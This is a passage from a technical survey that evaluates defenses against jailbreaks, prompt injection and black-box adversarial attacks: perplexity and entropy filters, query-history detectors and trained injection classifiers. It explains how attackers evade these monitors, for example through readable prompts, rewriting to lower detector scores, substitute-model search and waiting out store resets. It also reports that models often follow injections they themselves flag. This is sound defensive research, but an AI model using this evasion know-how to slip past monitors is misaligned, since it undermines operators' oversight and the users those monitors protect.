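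People can also write readable attacks by hand. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, assembled 100 readable jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. They tested each one on six open-weight models with five thresholds, producing 3,000 records. None exceeded the perplexity threshold, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The prompts had perplexities at or below those of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would have rejected most ordinary prompts.

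These prompts evaded the perplexity filter because they were written in ordinary prose, although nobody had designed them to evade it. Alon and Kamfonas had already acknowledged that their method would fail on jailbreaks written by people. High perplexity was a by-product of one way of searching for jailbreaks, and other methods do not produce it. The filter also cannot detect harmful projects made up of fluent requests that are individually harmless.

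### Accumulating small deviations

Some machine-written suffixes may be readable enough to pass a perplexity threshold yet still differ slightly from ordinary text throughout their length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested whether a detector could add up these small differences. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack programs, most of which aim for fluent text. They also selected 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of the prompts from three of the fluent programs.

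The selection made whole-prompt perplexity useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. The best windowed filter for each model, which used a window of 1, 10 or 15 tokens, still reached between 0.77 and 0.91, so many suffixes contained at least one improbable stretch. However, about a fifth of the attacks came from GCG, and its unreadable suffixes may account for part of that success.

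Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it. The operator's fixed instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, provide a baseline. The detector takes the median entropy over those instructions and a measure of the typical spread around it. It then expresses the entropy at each token t of the user's message as a number of spreads above or below the median, Zₜ, and keeps a running total:

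Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

In ordinary text the entropy should move above and below the baseline, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If 20 tokens in a row are each half a spread above the median, the total rises by 10, even though no single token would look unusual. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Statisticians call this procedure CUSUM (cumulative sum).

The running total of entropy reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91 across six models. It beat the best windowed filter on four models, tied on one and lost on one. In a separate comparison on one of the six, LLaMA-2-7B, most of the improvement came from accumulating scores rather than from using entropy. A running total of each token's improbability, the quantity that perplexity averages, had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for entropy.

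The false-positive rate was still high. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, about one in five flagged prompts was harmless. Since half the test prompts were attacks, this implies that the detector flagged roughly 22% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, and an operator could choose a stricter threshold, but the detector would need a far lower false-positive rate to be useful by itself where attacks are rare. None of the five attack programs was designed to keep the running total low, so the results also don't show how the detector would perform against an adaptive attacker.

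Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using a perplexity filter to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower classifier that checks for unsafe content. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this cut calls to LLaMA Guard by 34% to 42%, depending on its version, with no loss of overall accuracy. Every attack in the stream had an optimised suffix. A harmful request in plain English would probably not trigger the filter, so it would never reach LLaMA Guard, which might have recognised it.

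### The cost to the attacker

A filter that fails to stop a determined attacker could still be worthwhile if it multiplied the computation an attack needs many times over, because that could make the attack impractical for most people. Jain and colleagues argued that computation is the natural limit on attacks against language models. An image attack has to stay inconspicuous, but often nobody inspects a prompt before the model processes it, so the attacker is limited by the amount of searching required. The GCG attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

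*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares jailbreak attacks under limits on computation and perplexity. Its filter measures perplexity with an N-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token from counts of short token sequences in a large body of text. These counts don't depend on the chatbot under attack, so researchers can compare attacks on different chatbots by one standard. They can also look up which sequences caused a high perplexity score.

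The researchers adapted popular attacks to these limits before comparing them. Success rates against safety-tuned chatbots were lower than earlier work had reported, which is consistent with the view that filters hinder attackers. But programs that search directly over tokens, as GCG does, clearly outperformed those that use a language model to write the prompt. In Jain and colleagues' tests, adapted GCG prompts had lost nearly all their effect, so this kind of search seems to have worked better under a perplexity limit here.

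A filter has to multiply the cost of a cheap attack many times over to make a difference. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even if a filter made such an injection ten times as expensive, it would cost less than $100. An attacker also pays for the search only once if the result works on many targets. Shi and colleagues looked specifically for injections that would work across many conversations, because an attacker could then reach many users at little cost.

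An attacker can also switch to a different kind of search. The effort needed to get past a filter is set by the easiest attack that passes it, and readable attacks may take less effort than unreadable ones even without a filter. Against the filtered Gemini 2.0, TAP needed 1,080 queries to find its best injection, while Beam Search needed about 50,000. An attacker needs no effort to produce the jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues took from public forums.

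A chatbot already calculates token probabilities as it processes a prompt, so Shi and colleagues expected that a well-designed perplexity filter might need no extra computation. The filter can block unmodified copies of published GCG suffixes, which otherwise take no skill to use. This is a reasonable use for it, provided the operator sends flagged prompts for further checks and does not treat unflagged prompts as safe.

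## Detecting an attack from the history of queries

Perplexity filters and statistical tests for altered images examine one input at a time, and both fail when the attacker can make that input look ordinary. Query-history detection instead examines a series of queries for signs that an attacker is searching for an input that works. An attacker who lacks the model's parameters has to send many nearly identical inputs to find one, and these can reveal the search even if the input it finds looks ordinary.

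### Why a black-box attacker repeats queries

An attacker without the classifier's parameters cannot calculate how each pixel affects its output, and has to estimate this from its answers. One kind of attack submits many copies of a teapot photograph with slightly different random noise, uses the answers to estimate which changes favour the label "tortoise", takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Another starts from a photograph of a tortoise and moves it gradually towards the teapot, checking that the label stays "tortoise". Both send long runs of similar images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary photographs.

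*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on adversarial examples, argues that the usual tests let attackers probe a model by brute force, as though no operator would notice. It counts an attack as successful only if the attacker fools the classifier and avoids detection. In its experiments, detectors that stored only the last 50 queries were effective against ordinary search programs.

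### A separate record for each account

A query-history detector uses a feature extractor to turn each query into a compact description. It keeps these descriptions in a query store and uses a similarity measure to compare each new one with those of earlier queries. If the result crosses a threshold, the operator takes action, such as refusing the query or closing the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each account's queries separately. For every new query, it finds the k most similar earlier queries and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

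A simplified version uses the distortion between two images as their distance, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 5, and an account that has already sent five images now sends another noisy copy of the teapot.

| Earlier query | Distance from the new query |
|---|---|
| Teapot, first copy | 0.03 |
| Teapot, second copy | 0.04 |
| Teapot, third copy | 0.05 |
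| Dog | 11 |
| Lorry | 14 |

The three nearest queries have an average distance of (0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.04, so the detector raises an alarm. If the account had sent a photograph of a frog instead, the three smallest distances might have been 9, 12 and 12, which average 11, and the detector would not have raised an alarm.

The real detector uses 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that if a user submitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order, 0.1% of the images would trigger an alarm. This gave a threshold of 5.069 for distances between pixels. One standard attack sent probes with an average distance of 0.032. Spreading the probes about as widely as the attack could tolerate raised the average to 2.32, still less than half the threshold.

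Pixel distance, however, is a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike. Adding 0.05 to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77, although the picture is only slightly brighter. The full detector therefore extracts features with a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained to give similar descriptions to shifted, rotated and brightened copies of a picture. When an attacker changed the brightness of each query by a larger amount, the pixel version raised an average of 60 alarms per successful attack, compared with 481 for the neural-network version.

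The two unmodified attacks in the study always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 alarms and the other 6,377. If the operator closes the account after each alarm, the attacker needs that many accounts to make one adversarial example. Both attacks triggered about one alarm every 51 queries. This is close to the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can check another.

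The adaptive attack that Chen and colleagues considered most effective used a second neural network to disguise its queries. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms on average. Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of avoiding all alarms by sending enough unrelated queries to push the revealing ones out of the store. With a store of 10,000 queries and Google's image-classification prices at the time, one adversarial image would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without a detector. This estimate favors the attacker by assuming that they know in advance which queries would cause an alarm.

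An attacker can hide the search for an adversarial example from any query-history detector by training a substitute classifier, running the search on it in private, and submitting only the finished image. In Chen and colleagues' tests of attacks that aimed for any wrong label, such images fooled an unprotected classifier 59% or 74% of the time, depending on the method. Training the classifier on adversarial examples made for other models cut these figures to about 16% and 14%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

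### One record for everyone

Closing an attacker's account stops the attack only if new accounts are hard to get. Chen and colleagues' detector clears an account's history after an alarm, and an attacker with another account can continue from the same image. Li, Shan and colleagues tested this detector against attackers who continued after an alarm. It flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, and the attacks succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

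Their own detector, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users. A shared store can become very large, so Blacklight reduces every image to a fingerprint of 50 numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image, it does this in four steps:

1. It groups brightness levels, which run from 0 to 255, into bands 50 levels wide. Most tiny changes disappear at this stage.
2. It arranges the 3,072 colour values in a single row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
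3. It applies a hash function to each run. Identical runs always produce the same number, while runs that differ even slightly produce unrelated numbers.
4. It sorts the results and keeps the top 50.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two near-copies usually share most of their fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers in its fingerprint match those in any stored fingerprint. The hash function also uses a secret random value, so an attacker cannot work out which runs will be in the fingerprint.

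| Part | Chen and colleagues' detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Neural network that produces 256 numbers | 50 hashes of short runs of pixels |
| Query store | One for each account | One for all users |
| Similarity measure | Average distance to the 50 nearest queries | Matching hashes in the closest fingerprint |
| Threshold | Set to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images | More than 25 matches out of 50 |
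| Action | Close the account | Refuse the query |

Refusing a query harms an innocent user less than closing their account. It also denies the attacker the answer required to continue the search. Opening more accounts does not help the attacker, because the earlier queries remain in the shared store. But Blacklight periodically empties the store to save space, so an attacker could stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li, Shan and colleagues calculated that, with daily resets, the fastest attack they tested on CIFAR-10 would take about three years.

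The Blacklight evaluation used five attacks on four image collections and allowed each attack up to 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every attack, often within seven queries, and none succeeded when it refused the queries it flagged. In 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and image collection, fewer than half the attacks finished within 100,000 queries even without a defence, so the 0% success rate is weaker evidence in those cases. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence, because the typical undefended attack needed between 760 and 6,447 queries. The conference version of *Blacklight* (2022) also applies the method to text classification.

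In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later used an adaptive method to raise attack success to nearly 100% against four query-history defences, including Blacklight and the per-account detector.

### Catching attacks and flagging innocent queries

A black-box search needs similar queries, but an attacker can make them differ more than a standard attack program does. A detector needs a looser threshold to catch them. On CIFAR-10, lowering Blacklight's threshold from 25 matches to 15 helped it catch attacks that made larger changes, but raised its false-positive rate from about zero to 0.74%.

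Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, set out this conflict formally. They define the two rates as

detection rate = P( ‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ )

false-positive rate = P( ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ )

Here H is the feature extractor, x is an image the attacker has already submitted, δ is the noise added to make the next probe, x₁ and x₂ are two ordinary images, and τ is the threshold. A larger τ can only increase both probabilities.

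A toy model shows how the spread of the probes affects the result. The detector rounds each of the d numbers in an image to the nearest whole number and flags any query that rounds to the same values as an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each number. A number that starts exactly at a whole number still rounds to it with probability s = 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. All d numbers do so with probability sᵈ, which leads to the limit

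detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − sᵈ) × (1 − false-positive rate)

For an image of only ten numbers and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 63% when β is 0.25. If the attacker doubles β to 0.5, the limit falls to 3%. The formula printed by Hooda and colleagues gives a much looser limit because of a slip in the last step. The formula uses the probability that every number changes, but a single change is enough to avoid a match. Their limit is still valid, but for an image with thousands of numbers it allows a detection rate of almost 100%.

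In their experiments with Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA, on collections of up to a million images, catching more probes always meant flagging more ordinary images, and wider probes made this trade-off worse. But wider probes also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to change the image. A defence could therefore work if every probe wide enough to escape detection were too wide to be useful to the attacker. Feng and colleagues' successful attacks on four defences imply that those defences did not meet this condition.

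The false-positive rate also depends on the size of the store. Hooda and colleagues define a false positive for one pair of images, but an operator compares each query with every image in the store. Suppose two unrelated images match once in a million comparisons, and the comparisons are independent. A query then has a 0.005% chance of a false match in a store of 50 images, but a 63% chance in a store of a million. A store shared across accounts prevents attackers from evading detection by changing accounts, but because it holds more images, it needs a much more selective similarity measure.

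Innocent images are often related, too. Blacklight's original false-positive rate, below 0.1%, was measured on standard test collections of mostly unrelated images. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) submitted the frames of 100 face videos as queries. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%.

### Judging groups of linked queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose query provenance analysis, which evaluates a group of related queries instead of a single match. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low threshold. Over time, an attack produces a large connected group, while most ordinary queries remain alone or in small groups.

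Query provenance analysis adds up the similarities of the links in each group of queries. It selects groups with unusually high totals, then uses a neural network to check whether their links form the pattern of a search. A group of 500 attack queries joined by 499 links with a similarity of 0.2 has a total of about 100, while four holiday photographs joined by three links of 0.9 have a total of 2.7. Blacklight's threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, so it would flag the photographs and miss the attack.

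This approach held the adaptive method's average success rate to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. It also flagged only 0.23% of the video frames. Its worst result was a 20% success rate for one attack on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attacks that sometimes succeeded within ten queries, too few for their detector, which considers only groups of more than 15.

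The adaptive method received the new detector's decisions while it searched, which makes this a harder test than a static one. But its designers had developed it against detectors that judge single matches. The study included no attack designed to disrupt the links or keep the group's total low, so the 4% figure may be too optimistic.

The estimate for patient attackers is also optimistic. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who waited for a daily reset after each detection would need an average of 333 days. But that average includes some very slow attacks, and by the same calculation one of the fastest would take about four days. It needed 167 queries to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and the detector flagged it after about 45.

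Attack queries made up 1% of the queries in the main tests, and 98% of the queries the detector flagged were attacks. On average, it caught 96% of attack queries and flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. At those rates, if only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, about 19% of flagged queries would be attacks. An operator might accept that if it only refuses the flagged queries, but probably not if it closes the accounts that sent them.

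### Does evasion require visible noise?

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, propose another response to the adaptive method. Their detector first searches for similar queries, using secret random choices to make its similarity measure harder to learn. It then examines the probabilities the classifier assigned to those queries. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift. The detector applies a statistical test for this dependence and raises an alarm only if the queries are both similar and related in this way.

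The second stage removes many false alarms. In a test on CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of surveillance-camera stills and 97 of 100 sequences made by adding random noise to one image. The new detector flagged none of these harmless sequences and still caught all 100 attack sequences. In a separate test on ImageNet, Lee and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 6%, but they define it there as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it is not comparable with the usual false-positive rate.

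Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker could evade their detector only by adding so much noise that the adversarial example would no longer look like the original, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed random changes of up to 13.7 brightness levels to escape the similarity check, compared with 6.5 to escape Blacklight. No attack on the similarity check succeeded within 50,000 queries.

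However, these noise figures describe the probes, which do not need to look natural. Only the final image has to resemble the original, and the attacker can discard the rest. No attack succeeded, so there were no final images to measure. The experiment fits a different explanation, which Hooda and colleagues had studied. Very noisy probes may give the attacker too little information to complete the search.

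The evidence for that explanation is limited as well. Lee and colleagues used 20 images from each dataset, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their version of the adaptive method may also have been weak. It never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported that the same two attacks succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with a limit of 100,000 queries. The ImageNet result is more informative because the attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time on that dataset and still failed against the new check.

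They tested the adaptive method against the similarity check alone and did not test an attack aimed at the second stage, though an attacker needs to evade only one of the two. Their results suggest that the new similarity check is harder to evade than Blacklight's, but do not establish that evasion requires visible noise.

### Innocent users who search

These detectors respond to repeated probing around one input, regardless of why someone is sending the queries. Such probing is more closely tied to the attack than the odd pixels or improbable words that other structural detectors flag. An attacker can make the probes less alike or search on a substitute model, but any search on the protected model depends on its answers to the attacker's queries.

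Innocent people can behave the same way. Suppose a shopping website automatically sorts products by their photographs, and it keeps filing a seller's teapot under garden ornaments. After each wrong answer, the seller changes the picture and uploads it again, first cropping it, then brightening it, then trying a plain background. Lee and colleagues' second stage can recognise a surveillance camera's similar queries as harmless because they do not depend on the classifier's earlier answers, but the seller's queries do. Neither their harmless test sequences nor the video frames that Li, Zhang and colleagues used included users of this kind.

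A researcher the website hired to test its classifier might run the same program as an attacker. Their query histories could then be identical, and the operator could tell them apart only by knowing who had permission. Monitoring language-model users for misuse across sessions is a different problem, because requests that serve one harmful project may not resemble each other.

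## Classifiers for prompt injection

Whether an instruction is a prompt injection depends on where it appears. If it is planted in text that the model should treat only as information, it is an injection whether it asks for a pancake recipe or the user's passwords. In principle, a detector could ignore the topic and the writer's purpose and look only for instructions in places that should contain none, since the attacker can hardly avoid including one.

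Prompt injections are hard to detect because ordinary documents are full of instructions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing assistants, that web pages contain button labels, navigation and help text, all of which tell the reader to do something. A detector has to separate these from instructions that would divert the model. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow a document's instructions, such as the steps in a set-up guide. Whether a text is "only data" therefore depends on the user's request, which many detectors never see.

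Even a researcher who defines injection by structure may be unsure which planted instructions to count. In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas used attacks from BIPIA, a public collection of instructions to plant in documents. Biswas left out requests such as recommending a book, arguing that a detector may be right to ignore such harmless tasks, but kept requests to translate the answer into another language, although another passage lists translation among the harmless tasks. Under the strict structural definition, both kinds of request are injections.

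### How trained detectors work

Most injection detectors are small language models retrained as classifiers. Well-known examples are a detector from the security company ProtectAI, Meta's Prompt Guard, and PIGuard, whose developers also assembled NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts with suspicious wording.

To build a classifier, the developer starts with a BERT-type model, which reads a whole passage at once and converts it into a list of numbers. A final layer turns these numbers into a probability for each label, such as "safe" and "injection". The developer then trains the model on harmless prompts and known injections and jailbreaks, and the operator chooses the probability of injection above which an input is flagged. These detectors are small enough to run on every input. Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, whereas even a modest chatbot has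 several billion.

This training does not require the detector to learn to recognise misplaced instructions. If most attacks in the training data mention crimes or contain a few stock phrases, the detector can score well by recognising those features, and may then miss an injection that has neither.

### Wording and position

Biswas tested this by independently varying whether an instruction's wording was harmful or harmless and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. A detector that responds to structure should score an instruction higher inside a document than alone, because someone who sends it alone may be making a request. A detector that responds to content should score harmful wording higher than harmless wording in both positions. The table shows the average probability of attack that each detector assigned.

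| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Moving an instruction into a document lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the larger Prompt Guard's score for harmless wording, which rose from 0.001 to 0.005. A harmless-sounding instruction inside a document is still an injection, but all three detectors gave it a low score.

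Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to content rather than structure. The larger Prompt Guard fits this conclusion best. It scored harmful wording about 100 times as high as harmless wording when the instruction stood alone, and 14 times as high inside a document. ProtectAI's detector does not fit, because it gave standalone instructions a higher score when their wording was harmless. It seems to respond to a command on its own but miss it among other text. In a follow-up test, Biswas surrounded harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the added length did not cause the low score in the document.

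In another test, Biswas added a sentence addressed to the classifier, full of typical injection vocabulary, to about 210 attacks. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%, and the miss rate of ProtectAI's detector fell from 68% to 19%. This suggests that both detectors respond to wording that resembles the attacks they were trained on. Such wording may be harmful, or it may be a stock way of giving orders to a machine, but neither depends on the instruction being in the wrong place.

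### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts and kept that threshold for every other test. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed. The last column is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model asked to judge whether an input contains a prompt injection.

| Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | Language-model judge |
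|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Standalone injections | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |

The three trained detectors did well only on jailbreaks, which resemble their training data. The judge ranked documents with harmless-sounding injections above clean ones fairly reliably (AUROC 0.91). However, the added sentence that helped the trained detectors raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%, because the judge itself follows instructions.

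The threshold also produced many more false alarms on documents than the intended 1%. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of 778 clean documents, and the larger Prompt Guard flagged 15%. When Biswas raised the thresholds until each detector flagged only 1% of these documents, the three detectors missed 96–100% of the harmless-sounding injections. No threshold could have worked for ProtectAI's detector, because it tended to score clean documents higher than documents containing these injections (AUROC 0.42).

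Half of the attacked inputs whose length Biswas checked were no longer than 19 tokens, including the injection, so many of the documents were only a line or two. The documents also came from a single collection, and the injection was always at the end. Error rates could be different for full-length emails, although the padding test gives no reason to expect ProtectAI's detector to do better with more surrounding text.

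The attacks that the detectors missed rarely received borderline scores. The detectors gave them an average probability of attack between about 0.001 and 0.007, so a rule that sent only borderline cases to a slower, more careful check would have let these attacks through.

Many of the missed injections worked. Without any other defence, 41% to 43% of the injections worked on two small open-weight models. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard let through 53% to 68% of those that worked, and the smaller Prompt Guard let through nearly all of them.

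Biswas also tested an automated attack that rewrote 91 injections to lower the detector's score. The rewriting raised the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 59% to 99% and that of ProtectAI's detector from 65% to 87%. However, it also made the injections less effective against the target model, and only about one in six both escaped the detector and worked. In the full collection, 23% to 29% of the unmodified injections did both against the same model, so the rewriting did not help the attacker on average. The attack was designed only to lower the detector's score, and one that also tried to keep the injections effective would probably do better.

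### Adding rules about structure

If a detector does not learn structure from its examples, a developer can try to supply that structure with hand-written rules, as Akinrele and Gowda did. Their score adds 3.6 points for wording meant to cancel earlier instructions, 3.1 for text disguised as a system message and 2.8 for encoded or disguised text, with extra points when these appear together.

The score can also drop by 1.2 points when the text mentions research, a class or defensive work. This rule is a guess about the writer's purpose, so the score is not purely structural. Akinrele and Gowda limited the obvious abuse by cancelling the discount whenever the text also contains an attempted override, a disguise or a dangerous subject.

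They added the rules to three kinds of classifier, which used word frequencies, a numerical summary of each text's meaning, and RoBERTa, a language model similar to those in commercial detectors. The table shows how the word-frequency and RoBERTa classifiers did on the hardest test, in which the harmless examples came from NotInject.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
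|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.92 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| Word frequencies with phrase list and structural rules | 0.78 | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 11% | 35% | 57% |
| RoBERTa with structural rules | 0.76 | 28% | 44% | 53% |

The word-frequency classifier got much worse, mainly because Akinrele and Gowda added a simple list of suspicious phrases along with the rules, and a detector that gives extra weight to such phrases will do badly on NotInject. RoBERTa improved at the two strictest settings but got worse overall. On a larger test without deliberate lookalikes, the rules raised the share of injections it caught at a 1% false-positive rate only from 10% to 12%. The best way of adding them to the meaning-based classifier raised its accuracy on that test from 72% to 73%.

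ProtectAI's detector shows how much a result can depend on the choice of harmless examples. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 33% of the injections in the larger test, more than any other detector Akinrele and Gowda compared there. It caught only 0.3% when the harmless examples came from NotInject.

The rules may fail because they still depend on wording. They match phrases that people often use to override a model, wherever those phrases occur, and have no information about which parts of a prompt came from the user and which from a document.

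### Harmless prompts about security

People who work with language models often write harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about how injections work or instructions for a chatbot. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how often detectors block such prompts. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts. Two were small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third used word frequencies.

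The usual summary score in this field is F1, which combines recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On ordinary test data, DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 (a perfect detector scores 1) and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they were about subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. It flagged 31% of these, and 48% of another 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks.

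Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of the three detectors kept an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The lowest average flagging rate they could reach was about 23%. In one trained copy of DeBERTa, 63% of all the security-related prompts scored below 0.1 and 32% scored above 0.9. The detector was therefore as confident about its false alarms as Biswas's detectors were about the attacks they missed.

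Training on more harmless lookalikes helped only with prompts written in the same style. It nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on prompts from public collections. This is also a reason for caution about NotInject, which its creators built around words associated with attacks. They note that it may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts. A detector tuned to pass NotInject could still block harmless prompts from many security researchers.

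Structure also affected the detectors' output. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts from the security-related set and changed their form by enclosing them in a data format, surrounding them with other text or adding a heading like a system message's. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the whole set in its original form. It seems to have learned to associate unusual formatting with attacks, which makes it more likely to flag harmless data formatted that way.

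Ready-made detectors had similar problems. At its default setting, ProtectAI's detector flagged 22% of the harmless security-related prompts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% but missed 63% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Since Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, their false-alarm rates are not estimates for an average service. A company whose customers are programmers might come closer to these rates than a florist would.

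### Injections from working websites

Researchers wrote most of the injections in these tests and collected the harmless examples separately. A detector may then succeed by relying on differences in topic or style between the two groups. Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at the search company Perplexity, avoided this by pairing every attacked page with a clean copy that has the same text and layout but no injection. Of the 38,675 pairs, 32,187 use injections that a browsing assistant encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

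Chen and colleagues' search for these injections shows how often a working detector raises false alarms. They started with about 603,000 pages that the assistant's own classifier had flagged and roughly 549,000 more found by phrase-matching rules. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote twice on whether each page contained an instruction that tried to divert the assistant. Only 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its alarms would have been correct by this standard.

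They then tested 16 general-purpose and specialised models on 9,175 pairs. Among the models given only an instruction to look for injections, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1, at about 0.91 to 0.92 depending on the page format, but it also flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of the clean pages, but it missed more attacks and had an F1 of 0.84 to 0.87.

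An F1 above 0.9 on this test overstates how well a classifier would perform in use, because half the test pages contained attacks. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra's results imply that it caught about 96.5% of attacks and flagged 14.3% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, the model would raise about 965 correct alarms and 143,000 false ones per million pages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

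A much smaller detector did better. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 29,500 other pairs, and its F1 was 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on two other text formats. It flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML and between 5.8% and 7.4% in the other formats. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong labels, its training used a penalty that compares the two versions of a page:

penalty = log(1 + exp(m − f(attacked page) + f(clean page)))

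Here f is the detector's score and m is the margin by which the attacked page should score higher than its clean copy. Suppose m is 2. If the attacked page scores 3 and the clean copy scores 0, the penalty is about 0.3. If both score 3 because the detector is reacting to the page's topic, the penalty is about 2.1. Training therefore pushes the detector to respond to whatever the injection adds to the page.

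Of these detectors, this one comes closest to learning structure, but what it learned is uncertain. To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text around each injection while leaving the injection unchanged. In 24% of pairs, the injection and the page shared no language. The detector may therefore have partly learned to notice changes in style or language, which an attacker could avoid. Its test pages also came from the same source as its training pages, and these scores are for fixed injections.

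A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and compared their behaviour with their answers in a separate detection test. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. For some models, a separate detection step might therefore stop injections that the model would otherwise follow, if the operator could accept the false alarms.

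### Testing the effect on a model

DataSentinel and MELON do not judge the wording of a text at all. They let a model process it and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which is close to the definition of a successful injection. (Other detectors look for a similar change in the model's activations or attention.)

DataSentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then supplies the suspicious text. It treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key, since failure to do so probably means that something in the text diverted the model. DataSentinel trains this model to be especially sensitive to injections, including ones designed to avoid detection, and reports that it missed almost none.

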